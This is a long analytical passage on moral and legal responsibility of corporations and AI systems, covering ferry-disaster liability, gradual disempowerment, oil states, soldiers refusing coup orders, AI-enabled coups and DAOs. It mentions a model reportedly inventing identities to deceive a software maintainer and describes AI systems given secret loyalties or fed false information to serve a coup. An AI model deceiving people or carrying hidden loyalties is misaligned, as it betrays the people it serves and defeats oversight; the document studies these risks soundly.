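List proposes that society should allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. They might also need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. On this view, if the ferry company was not fit to be held responsible, regulators should not have let it run ferries.

This would be difficult to test for. The company had standing orders, job descriptions and managers in charge of safety, and an inspector who read only the documents might have approved it. Its replies to the captains showed its real attitude to safety. For a licence to be useful, inspectors would have to check what happens to complaints, both before and after granting it.

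List suggests a similar rule for AI systems that make important decisions on their own, under which regulators would permit them only if the systems, "or at least their legal representatives", are fit to be held responsible. He wants to prevent people from escaping blame by saying "the algorithm did it". When he made the proposal in 2021, he did not think any AI system was yet a full moral agent, so in practice the legal representatives would have to take responsibility.

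Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, and that its makers therefore cannot be responsible for all of its actions. List does not think unpredictability is a sufficient excuse. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is to blame partly because she knew it was unpredictable. But List accepts that gaps in responsibility are possible even when designers, owners and operators have all been careful.

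Robert Sparrow made a related objection about autonomous weapons. An officer who orders the use of such a weapon may have no control over whom it kills, so it is unfair to blame him fully, but the machine cannot be punished either. List's proposal partly avoids this because the representative would accept the responsibility in advance. That is fair if it means paying compensation, since insurers already take on risks they do not control, but much less fair if it means going to prison for a decision the representative could not have prevented.

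### Is a company open to reasons only because its members are?

A company is conversable, or open to reasons, through its people. When a customer complains that a product is dangerous, one employee reads the letter and another decides whether to withdraw the product. If a company is conversable only because its employees are, AI systems lack what makes companies conversable.

List holds that the mechanism does not matter, and the *Herald* case partly supports him. The captains understood the danger and gave good reasons for fitting lights, but the company did not respond. To be conversable, then, a company needs a structure that carries reasons from the people who have them to the people who can act on them, as well as conversable members.

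Conversable members may still be necessary. Laukyte accepts that groups get their capacity for moral judgment from their members and that AI systems cannot get it this way. She considers this capacity the hardest condition for AI to meet. In her example, a military robot comes across a child soldier who is about to shoot at civilians. The robot must make a morally significant choice, but it may not understand why the choice matters. Laukyte suggests that robots could learn from watching people behave well, and she sees nothing that would in principle prevent them from coming to reason about right and wrong.

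List describes two ways to build such a capacity. Engineers can program moral rules into a system, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all the rules it would need. They can also train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgment but makes its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Developers of today's language models rely heavily on training. These models can discuss moral reasons fluently and often change their answers in response, which makes them look more conversable than the ferry company. It is harder to establish whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that guide its actions. Sheen could find the managers' memos and question the people who wrote them, but nobody can yet say with the same confidence why a model acted as it did.

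### Do designers' choices excuse a machine?

If a hypnotist secretly gives a woman the desire to rob a bank, most people would not blame her for the robbery, even if she now thinks it was a good idea. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) use cases like this to argue that robots are not responsible. They argue that how an agent came to have its values matters, and that a robot whose values come from engineers lacks the kind of autonomy responsibility requires, whatever else it can do. List notes that they also reject the moral responsibility of groups.

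Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, agrees about machines but makes an exception for groups. A machine may choose its actions, but its designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices. This objection does not apply to groups because their attitudes supervene on those of human beings.

Bhargava and Velasquez reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think a company is like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls, because it can act only through its members and cannot refuse what they tell it to do. So if the members are responsible for a bad act, the company has an excuse. An autonomous AI system does not act through anybody, so it does not have this excuse. They conclude only that the comparison with companies does not help to show that AI systems are responsible.

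Their argument about companies is hard to accept. The neuroscientist is a problem because he interferes from outside with the victim's own way of deciding. Directors who debate and vote under a company's rules are the company's way of deciding. List similarly points out that a person's brain and muscles produce her actions, but nobody says that they force her to act. A company whose directors had taken bribes from a rival would be a better example of a manipulated company.

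Bhargava and Velasquez also consider harms for which no member is responsible. They argue that even if a company has beliefs and intentions, one must still show that the company committed the act. That may be hard to show when a lone employee does something strange, but it does not seem hard for the *Herald*, which sailed on the company's timetable, crewed by employees following company standing orders.

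The manipulation excuse is more plausible for AI. Laukyte replies that designers no more take away a machine's control over its actions than neurons take away a person's, but designers, unlike neurons, are not part of the agent. List's comparison with parents is better, since parents are separate from their child. However, designers can test thousands of versions of a machine and keep the one that behaves as they want, which parents cannot do with a child.

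The excuse applies only to the extent that the designers determined the behaviour. If engineers write a rule that makes a lending program reject applicants from a certain district, the program is carrying out their choice. But as far as anyone knows, nobody at Anthropic chose to have Mythos 5 invent identities to deceive a software maintainer. Courtenage suggests that designers of future machines may specify so little that their influence no longer excuses the machine. Developers would then have a strange incentive to give up control, because having less control over a system would strengthen their case for blaming it instead of themselves.

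Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, sets a different test. She thinks states and companies are moral agents because they can reflect on what they have done and change their rules and culture. A machine would need the same "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it. Until then, she argues, its plans still belong to its engineers and operators, and treating it as responsible would distract from them. This demand seems too strong if she means it literally, since no human can rewrite her own brain. A fairer test would be whether a system can reconsider its goals when it meets a good reason to. Her description of algorithms as static snapshots of their makers' values also fits trained agents less well than older, hand-written programs. But her warning about distraction is sound, particularly when the system's builders would benefit from it.

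### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that companies can have the equivalent of guilt, which offers a reply to the objection that punishing a company is pointless because it feels no pain. A person who feels guilty recognises that she did wrong, tries to repair the damage and changes how she behaves. A company's procedures can lead it to do all of this, whether or not it feels anything. Erskine likewise thinks that an agent can have duties without being conscious.

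Even if a company feels no guilt, punishment can influence it because people inside it care about money and reputation. Pettit thinks that if courts blame the company as a whole, and not just its managers, shareholders will have a reason to monitor the managers. But a fine may also hurt cleaners who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez cite, accepts that such punishment deters people but calls it unjust for this reason. Erskine makes the same point about sanctions on a guilty state, which can hurt people who had no say in what it did.

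Bhargava and Velasquez note that an AI system, unlike a company, has no members, so punishing it neither hurts innocent members nor deters guilty ones. People outside the system may still suffer. Erskine gives the example of an elderly person who depends on a care robot that the authorities dismantle. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have suggested that punishing one AI system could teach others to behave. That might happen if the others learned of the punishment and wanted to avoid it, but retraining them would usually be simpler.

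A fine would also have no effect on a system that owns no property. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected the same year, in *Of, for, and by the people*, that people could use such a robot to avoid liability. Its owner could leave it with too little money to pay its victims, and nobody could hold the robot to account in any other way. List proposes requiring assets or insurance. That would protect victims if the sums were large enough, but the money would come from people, who would then be the ones with a reason to make the system safer.

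If the main aim is compensation, we don't need to decide whether the system is responsible. List suggests strict liability as a fallback, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. One of his referees suggested treating an AI system more like an employee. If it acted unreasonably while pursuing its owner's purposes, the owner would be liable, just as an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving.

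These rules would compensate victims, but they would not do everything a manslaughter conviction does. In the Southall case, the prosecution argued that the public interest required denouncing the company more emphatically than a health and safety conviction could. A denunciation can shame a company's directors and drive away its customers. Denouncing an AI system can affect its developer in the same way, which suggests the developer is the better target.

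### Groups that mix people and AI

Most of this debate treats companies and AI systems as separate, but companies now use AI systems to do part of their work. In July 2025 Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop on the subject. PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* lists two themes. The first is how AI systems compare with groups, and the second is whether AI systems could be members of groups and, if so, how this might affect a group's obligations and responsibility. In the Institute's programme, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox's opening talk is about whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. Hess gave a keynote subtitled "Organizational Structure as AI Technology", which recalls List's view that group agents are a kind of AI.

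An example from Bhargava and Velasquez shows why mixed groups may be harder to correct. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the software keeps rejecting the same applicants. By contrast, they say, a group whose members all gave up their racist beliefs would stop behaving in a racist way. This is a little optimistic, since rules can stay in force for years after people stop believing in the reasons for them. Still, a clerk who has to apply an unfair rule may notice what it does to the family at her desk. If a bank replaces the clerk with software, its staff may all be fair-minded and never find out that the bank is treating applicants unfairly.

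A mixed group can also become less conversable without anyone intending it. The bank's spokesperson can still answer a complaint, but she may not know why the software rejected the applicant. List mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does. The record would help investigators after an accident, but it would help the spokesperson only if someone could turn it into reasons that the applicant could dispute.

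Suppose a modern ferry company let software decide when its ships were ready to sail, and one left with its doors open. No human would have played the enacting role. The rule of 2026 would make the company guilty only if a senior manager had committed an offence, and the managers might have bought the software in good faith after careful tests. Under the 2007 Act, a jury could still ask whether senior management had been grossly negligent in how it organised the work, for example by ignoring crews who reported that the software made mistakes. But the Act defines senior management as the persons who play significant roles in running the organisation, so it would be much harder to apply if software had taken over the senior managers' work too.

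## Oil-funded states and soldiers who refuse orders: how far power depends on people

A company that replaced its managers and staff with software would be harder to prosecute and would need fewer people to agree to work for it. States and corporations have always depended on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, shop elsewhere, hide their income or disobey, which gives the organisation some reason to keep them content. This protection is often poor. The East India Company, for example, had governed Bengal for over ninety years when its soldiers rebelled in 1857. If AI systems could do the work and carry the weapons, rulers and owners might lose even this reason to care what people want.

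The strongest argument that AI would break with the history of artificial agents is that it could let rulers govern a country without needing its people. Nobody has yet done this, but there are partial precedents. Some governments are funded largely by oil and have little need to tax their citizens. On several occasions, leaders have ordered soldiers to attack a crowd without knowing whether the soldiers would obey.

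### How people could become unnecessary

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The title is their term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. For the economy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people influence the economy by working and by spending what they earn. Firms compete for their labour and their custom.
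2. Once AI systems are better and cheaper than human workers, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to rivals that do not.
3. Wages become a smaller share of all income. Firms then have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to serve governments, investors and one another.
4. Firms also let AI systems decide what to buy and build, because human managers are too slow. In the end people may not understand the economy well enough to correct it.

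The argument about the state is similar:

1. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them.
2. If AI produces most of a country's income, the government can tax the companies that own it instead of taxing workers. It can also use AI systems for administration and policing.
3. Strikes and disobedience then cost the government little. Elections may continue, but people have no other way to put pressure on whoever wins.
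4. Changes in the economy and the state reinforce each other. Rich AI companies lobby for laws that favour automation, and these laws make them richer.

Suppose a country's nurses go on strike. Today the health minister has to negotiate, because patients will soon suffer and voters will blame the government. If machines could do the nurses' work, the minister could wait out the strike. The nurses could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by refusing to work.

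*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this power may be fairly recent. It points out that industry brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and that governments which needed mass armies faced demands for representation in return. The essay acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, but if these developments contributed, democracy depends partly on conditions that technology created and could remove.

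In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI will resemble oil more than the steam engine, because a few companies and states will control it and earn large revenues from it without needing many workers. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists and political scientists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, because a government gains little by educating people whose work it cannot tax. They also respond to the objection that some jobs will always go to humans. They say the government will have no incentive to pay for schools, even though parents may well prefer human teachers.

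Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations care about people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power, including by voting. In a democracy, citizens can still vote after their taxes have stopped mattering. The economic argument therefore works only if governments that do not need their citizens' money also become less answerable to them. Oil-funded states provide a way to test this.

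### What oil does to democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, is the best-known test. It used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross measured each country's dependence on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of its economy, and compared this with its score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income and several other differences. Countries that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. By his estimate, a country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of it.

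Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, which makes people less likely to demand a say. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the educated, specialised jobs that seem to help them organise. Only the first explanation is about taxes. The second suggests that a government may use its new income to make people obey, instead of merely losing interest in them.

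An effect of 1.5 points would matter, but it is far smaller than the gap between Norway and Saudi Arabia, and oil may not be its cause. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so the difference between Saudi Arabia and Denmark may have older causes.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with their own past. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its oil income rises. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no general tendency of this kind. Venezuela shows why the long view matters, since it had been a major oil producer for decades when it became a democracy in 1958, and it stayed democratic for about forty years. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin America's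 oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and took a large share of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross argued that oil has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies since about 1980, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. It makes sense that oil would free a government from depending on taxpayers only once the government received the revenue. But Ross was defending his own earlier finding, so this reply should not be taken as conclusive.

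Researchers also measure different things. Oil could help a dictator stay in office without harming an established democracy, and a study that measures both kinds of country on one scale may miss this. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner review two decades of research, comprising many hundreds of books and articles, and argue that the findings do not give a clear result. The most defensible reading is that oil revenue has probably helped some autocrats since the 1970s, and that nobody has shown that it regularly destroys democracies. This gives Drago and Laine some support, but less than the word "curse" suggests.

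### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

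*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, without accounting for this difference. Oman's mortality figures are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on the public when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south of the country and built schools and clinics partly to win people over. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he did need them to stay out of the rebellion. For the argument about AI, this means that people may keep some power when rulers stop depending on them in one way, if rulers still depend on them in another. Drago and Laine accept the history but doubt that AI-rich autocrats would have to make the same bargain, because such autocrats could use surveillance to find rebels early and autonomous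 drones to defeat them. If Drago and Laine are right, we can learn less about the future from oil states' tax records than from the loyalty of their soldiers.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. According to The Intelligence Curse, oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and the fund in which Norway invests its oil money is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, points out that the country was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts before it discovered oil. In a model described by Princeton's Andlinger Center, regions that have an educated population before extraction starts are much more likely to end up with a varied economy and strong institutions, although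 a shock can still push them into a dependence on the resource that is hard to escape.

A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, which the essay contrasts, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what good institutions achieve. The objection is fair, and the comparison is also limited because Norway never stopped needing its people. About 70 per cent of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians do most of the work of running the country and defend it as conscripts. Norway's example shows that a good democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what the same democracy would do if its citizens' work were worth nothing.

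### Replacing the people who refuse

A ruler who can pay for everything still needs people who will carry out orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this need too. Their examples of refusal include officials as well as soldiers. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon left office within a year.

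Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a seizure of power easier:

- A head of state or company chief could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and nobody might settle in advance what the robots should do if he broke the law.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. The danger is greatest inside an AI company, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next systems it helps to build, including ones that an army later buys.
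- A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, to hack into other people's military systems, or to design weapons in secret.

All three require AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, and the most direct route also requires robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has. But a leader would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 soldiers, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Both succeeded because no one else intervened. A leader with a few thousand loyal machines might therefore succeed, though he would still have to deal with any remaining human soldiers.

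The argument assumes that refusal by human soldiers really has stopped seizures of power. The Soviet Union's last summer provides the best-known case.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They wanted him to declare a state of emergency before he could sign a treaty giving more power to the Soviet republics. When he refused, they cut his telephone lines and kept him there. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Its eight members included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, so on paper it commanded nearly every armed person in the country.

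At first soldiers obeyed them, and several thousand drove into Moscow with hundreds of tanks and armoured vehicles. But the KGB's elite Alpha unit, positioned near the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, let him leave. He went to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, climbed onto a tank outside it and called the takeover illegal. That evening a major named Sergei Evdokimov moved a handful of tanks over to the parliament's side. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the building and put up barricades.

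On 20 August generals and security officers planned an assault for that night. Alpha was to lead it, with paratroopers and police clearing a way through the crowd. General Alexander Lebed, who had inspected the defences, warned that an attack would cause great bloodshed. Alpha's officers discussed the plan among themselves and decided not to take part, and other units found reasons to delay. Shortly after midnight three young men died when protesters tried to block a column of armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass. The assault did not take place, and in the morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. Gorbachev was back in Moscow by the early hours of 22 August.

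Participants later disagreed about whether anyone had given a final order to attack. Some of the plotters said they never intended to, a claim that would also have helped their defense in court. Either way, their own commanders had told them that they could not rely on the soldiers who would have to carry out an attack. The case also shows that a refusal can come late, since the same soldiers had obeyed orders to occupy the capital. Most of them never had to choose whether to shoot.

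### Beijing, June 1989

Two years earlier, the Chinese leadership had faced a similar problem and eventually solved it. Students and other protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks when the government declared martial law on 20 May 1989. Crowds surrounded the first army trucks and talked to the soldiers, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts.

Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The authorities arrested him, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took over, and the leadership brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June 1989, soldiers, including some from Xu's own army, shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred to several thousand.

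A single refusal may achieve nothing. Xu could not know whether other generals would follow him, and his superiors had time to replace him. In Moscow, officers were talking to one another, Yeltsin gave them a lawful authority to obey instead, and the plotters seemed unsure. Each officer who hesitated made it safer for the next to do so. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that soldiers in stable democracies stay loyal to the constitution partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same.

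AI would change this in a way that neither case fully covers. If an army's robots all ran copies of one model, they would all refuse an order or all obey it, so no major could change sides first and persuade his colleagues. If they refused, a ruler could have the model retrained, which would be like replacing every officer in the Chinese army overnight with one who agreed. This is one reason to take seriously Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup.

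### Could AI systems refuse instead?

An AI system might refuse unlawful orders more dependably than a frightened conscript. It has no family for a ruler to threaten, and its developer can test in advance how it responds to thousands of such orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train the character of its Claude models, compares Claude with a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". It says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, remarks that people normally reserve this kind of conscientious objection for beings with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

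The promise may not cover military systems. Anthropic says that the document is for its general-access models and that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it, and a military system would be a specialised use. A writer at Lawfare also objects to the name "constitution", because a constitution in the political sense limits a ruler to protect the ruled, whereas here a company is describing how it wants its product to behave. The company can rewrite that description. A legislature could make such refusals compulsory, but the protection would then come from the legislature and last only as long as someone enforced it.

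Machines may also be easier to deceive than soldiers. The officers of Alpha knew who Yeltsin was and could see who was standing outside the parliament. An AI system might have only the information its operators gave it, and Davidson and colleagues point out that operators could feed it false news or train it on false claims. A ruler might also look for a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously but that a system trained to follow the letter of the law would accept. Human soldiers have believed plenty of lies too, so these problems are not obviously worse than those of human armies, but it would be rash to replace soldiers before finding out whether they are.

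### Would institutions, owners or protesters hold out?

People sometimes keep following rules that no longer serve the powerful. Davidson and colleagues mention the American presidents who followed George Washington's example and did not seek a third term, long before the law forbade it. Norway's parliament could use its oil fund to buy elections, but it has not. Such habits and laws could protect people for some time after their work had lost its value.

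A court judgment against a government works because police officers, clerks and bank staff act on it. The Soviet constitution did not by itself stop the 1991 coup plotters in Moscow. Officers also had to be willing to treat Yeltsin's orders as lawful and the plotters' orders as unlawful. If machines did all of these jobs, institutions could survive only if the machines followed the law rather than whoever currently gave them instructions.

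Tom Davidson also criticises the theory of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people will own the machines. If human wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, he argues, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give people the proceeds. He expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to end up with power, rather than humans losing it altogether. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though AI systems pursue the goals people want is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing other goals.

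Davidson's objection is persuasive about humanity as a whole, but it gives the nurses little reassurance. Most people own few shares, and property is only as safe as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or government payments has nothing to fall back on if a new government takes them away. The objection therefore narrows the argument's conclusion from "people lose power" to "most people lose power", which would still be a great change.

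The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that theories of this kind leave out resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that their society moves towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects people who foresee losing their livelihoods to organise, vote and break things, perhaps well before AI can replace them, and thinks the conflict could send events in a quite different direction. He is right that history is full of such reversals. But most of the opposition he has in mind relies on leverage that AI would weaken, so his argument is strongest for the next few years, while strikes and refusals still do damage, and gets weaker the longer people wait.

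A loss of influence would also have to be permanent to justify the most alarming descriptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more automation alone does not show a permanent loss. People must have lost the practical ability to challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic way to regain it. Several oil states have become democracies while still producing oil, which suggests that recovery is possible, but their people could still protest in the streets and appeal to the soldiers.

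### How good is the comparison with oil?

Oil and AI differ in several ways that weaken the comparison. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and educate people for them. AI does not run out, so Drago and Laine infer that the AI version of the curse would be worse. But an oil field keeps its value with little effort from its owner, whereas an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose customers to competitors.

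It is also unclear whether governments would get the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models what would happen to Britain if AI and robots took over most work. In the simulation, the lasting profits go to the owners of the AI technology. British firms pay them licence fees, which the firms can deduct from their taxable profits. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing from these profits, and a tax on robots misses them too. To tax them, Britain would need a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fees as they left the country. It could also encourage competition among AI suppliers, which would shrink the profits but leave nothing to tax.

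A country in this position would be more like an oil producer before nationalisation, when foreign companies took much of the money, than like modern Kuwait. Its government would lose the taxes that workers used to pay without gaining an income of its own. It might then become more dependent on a few foreign companies, and votes at home would do little to fix that. Drago and Laine's resource curse is a different danger, and seems more likely in the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

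### AI that serves a ruler and AI that rules

An AI system can serve a power holder, as a drone guarding a palace does, or it can hold power itself and decide what happens to people. Oil-funded states and soldiers who refuse orders are evidence only about the first case, because oil revenue makes no decisions and the troops in Beijing were carrying out other people's. These examples show that human rulers can do more, and need to listen less, when their money does not come from taxpayers and their forces will not refuse orders. The evidence about forces is fairly good, but the evidence about money is mixed.

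For AI to rule, something further would have to happen. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them, or people might hand them property and offices. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents so that the law can hold them liable. It considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment, and answers that the gains from automation will flow somewhere in any case, that governments can redistribute them, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. That answer is reasonable if governments remain willing to act, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

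An AI that serves a ruler could also end up ruling by accident. A comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* observes that a person who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it completely, because no people would be left who could control it. By removing the people who could check him, he would also have removed those who could check the AI. Runciman fears that states and machines might come to work together and leave people out, and in this case the ruler would be left out too.

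Rulers can keep their titles after losing their power. Britain collects its taxes in the name of a king who has no say in setting them. British kings lost control of taxation because people with their own interests took it from them, not because the kings' servants had quietly become more competent. Parliament fought and executed one king and drove another into exile. In each case, people could take power because the king needed their money and soldiers.

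## The DAO and Ooki DAO: organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and its main rules in a computer program and has no directors or officers. It therefore lacks most of the people who, in a state or a company, could refuse to carry out a decision. The program runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions stored as identical copies on many computers around the world. People take part by acquiring tokens, digital units that usually give holders votes in proportion to the number they hold. If enough holders vote to pay a supplier, the program can release the money without a treasurer's signature.

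### How Ethereum's users overruled The DAO's code

The first large organisation of this kind was called The DAO. It opened at the end of April 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether, and was meant to be an investment fund without managers. Anyone could buy tokens with ether, and the holders would vote on which projects to fund. In about four weeks it raised around 12 million ether from roughly 11,000 holders. This was worth some $150 million and made up about 14 per cent of all the ether in existence. However, a small group of "curators" had to approve a project before it could receive money.

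Under The DAO's terms of sale, the code itself was the agreement and overrode any description of it in ordinary language. On 17 June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code to drain about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. In an anonymous letter the next day, someone claimed to be the attacker and to have taken the ether legitimately, since the code allowed it. Nobody confirmed who wrote the letter, but if the code was the whole agreement, it is hard to say what rule the attacker had broken.

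Most Ethereum users who expressed a view wanted the money returned anyway. The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about it. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that would move the ether to a program from which token holders could reclaim it. They could not force anyone to install it, because everyone who ran one of the network's computers chose which version to use. In an online poll weighted by ether, 87 per cent of the votes favoured the change, but these votes represented less than 6 per cent of all ether.

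On 20 July 2016 most of the network switched to the new version, which let token holders get their money back. A minority refused, arguing that nobody could rely on a blockchain if its users would override the record whenever they disliked a result. They kept the old version running, and it became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the ether.

The people running the network therefore made the final decision. The DAO's code had worked as written, and its members had no vote that could reverse the loss. Thousands of people could refuse to recognise the payment afterwards, but this was a much weaker check than a bank clerk able to stop the payment would have been, since it took a month and needed most of the network to agree.

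People have also been reluctant to use this check again. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled another program on Ethereum and locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. When holders voted on a rescue the following year, 55 per cent of the votes went against it, and the ether stayed locked. The DAO had held so much of the currency that many of the people deciding whether to rescue it had a stake in the outcome, so a smaller organisation could not count on the same help.

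### Serving papers on a body with no address

Ooki DAO began as an ordinary company, bZeroX, owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The two founders held digital keys that let them change the code, suspend trading and redirect customers' funds. In August 2021 they handed the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2022) quotes Kistner telling users that if regulators asked the founders to comply with the law, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

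The code automated less than the word "autonomous" suggests. Token holders discussed proposals on an online forum and then voted. For example, they approved a budget for marketing and legal costs, and compensated members who had lost money in a security breach. According to the CFTC, people then carried out the approved proposals.

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders, who agreed to pay $250,000 and stop taking part in Ooki DAO. On the same day it sued the DAO itself for running an unregistered trading business and failing to check its customers' identities. A court cannot hear a case like this until the plaintiff has delivered the papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address or officer to accept them. The CFTC therefore sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum. Soon afterwards someone on the forum acknowledged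 the lawsuit and discussed what to do next.

Two groups that promote decentralised finance and two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet, and that the CFTC should have found individual members to serve. The court learned at a hearing in December that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. The Block's *Federal judge orders CFTC to serve Ooki DAO founders* reports that Judge William Orrick wanted the CFTC to serve "at least one identifiable Token Holder" if it could, and that he ordered it to serve both men.

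Orrick then ruled that Ooki DAO had received proper notice and that the CFTC could sue it as an unincorporated association. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) applies California's definition of such an association, which has four parts:

- It is a group of two or more persons. The token holders were persons, and none of the objectors denied it.
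- Its members joined by mutual consent. Anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could have sold their tokens or given them away.
- It has a common lawful purpose. The holders' purpose was to govern the trading software, which would have been lawful if they had followed the regulations.
- It acts under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise it. Orrick thought fairness did require this, because the software was breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

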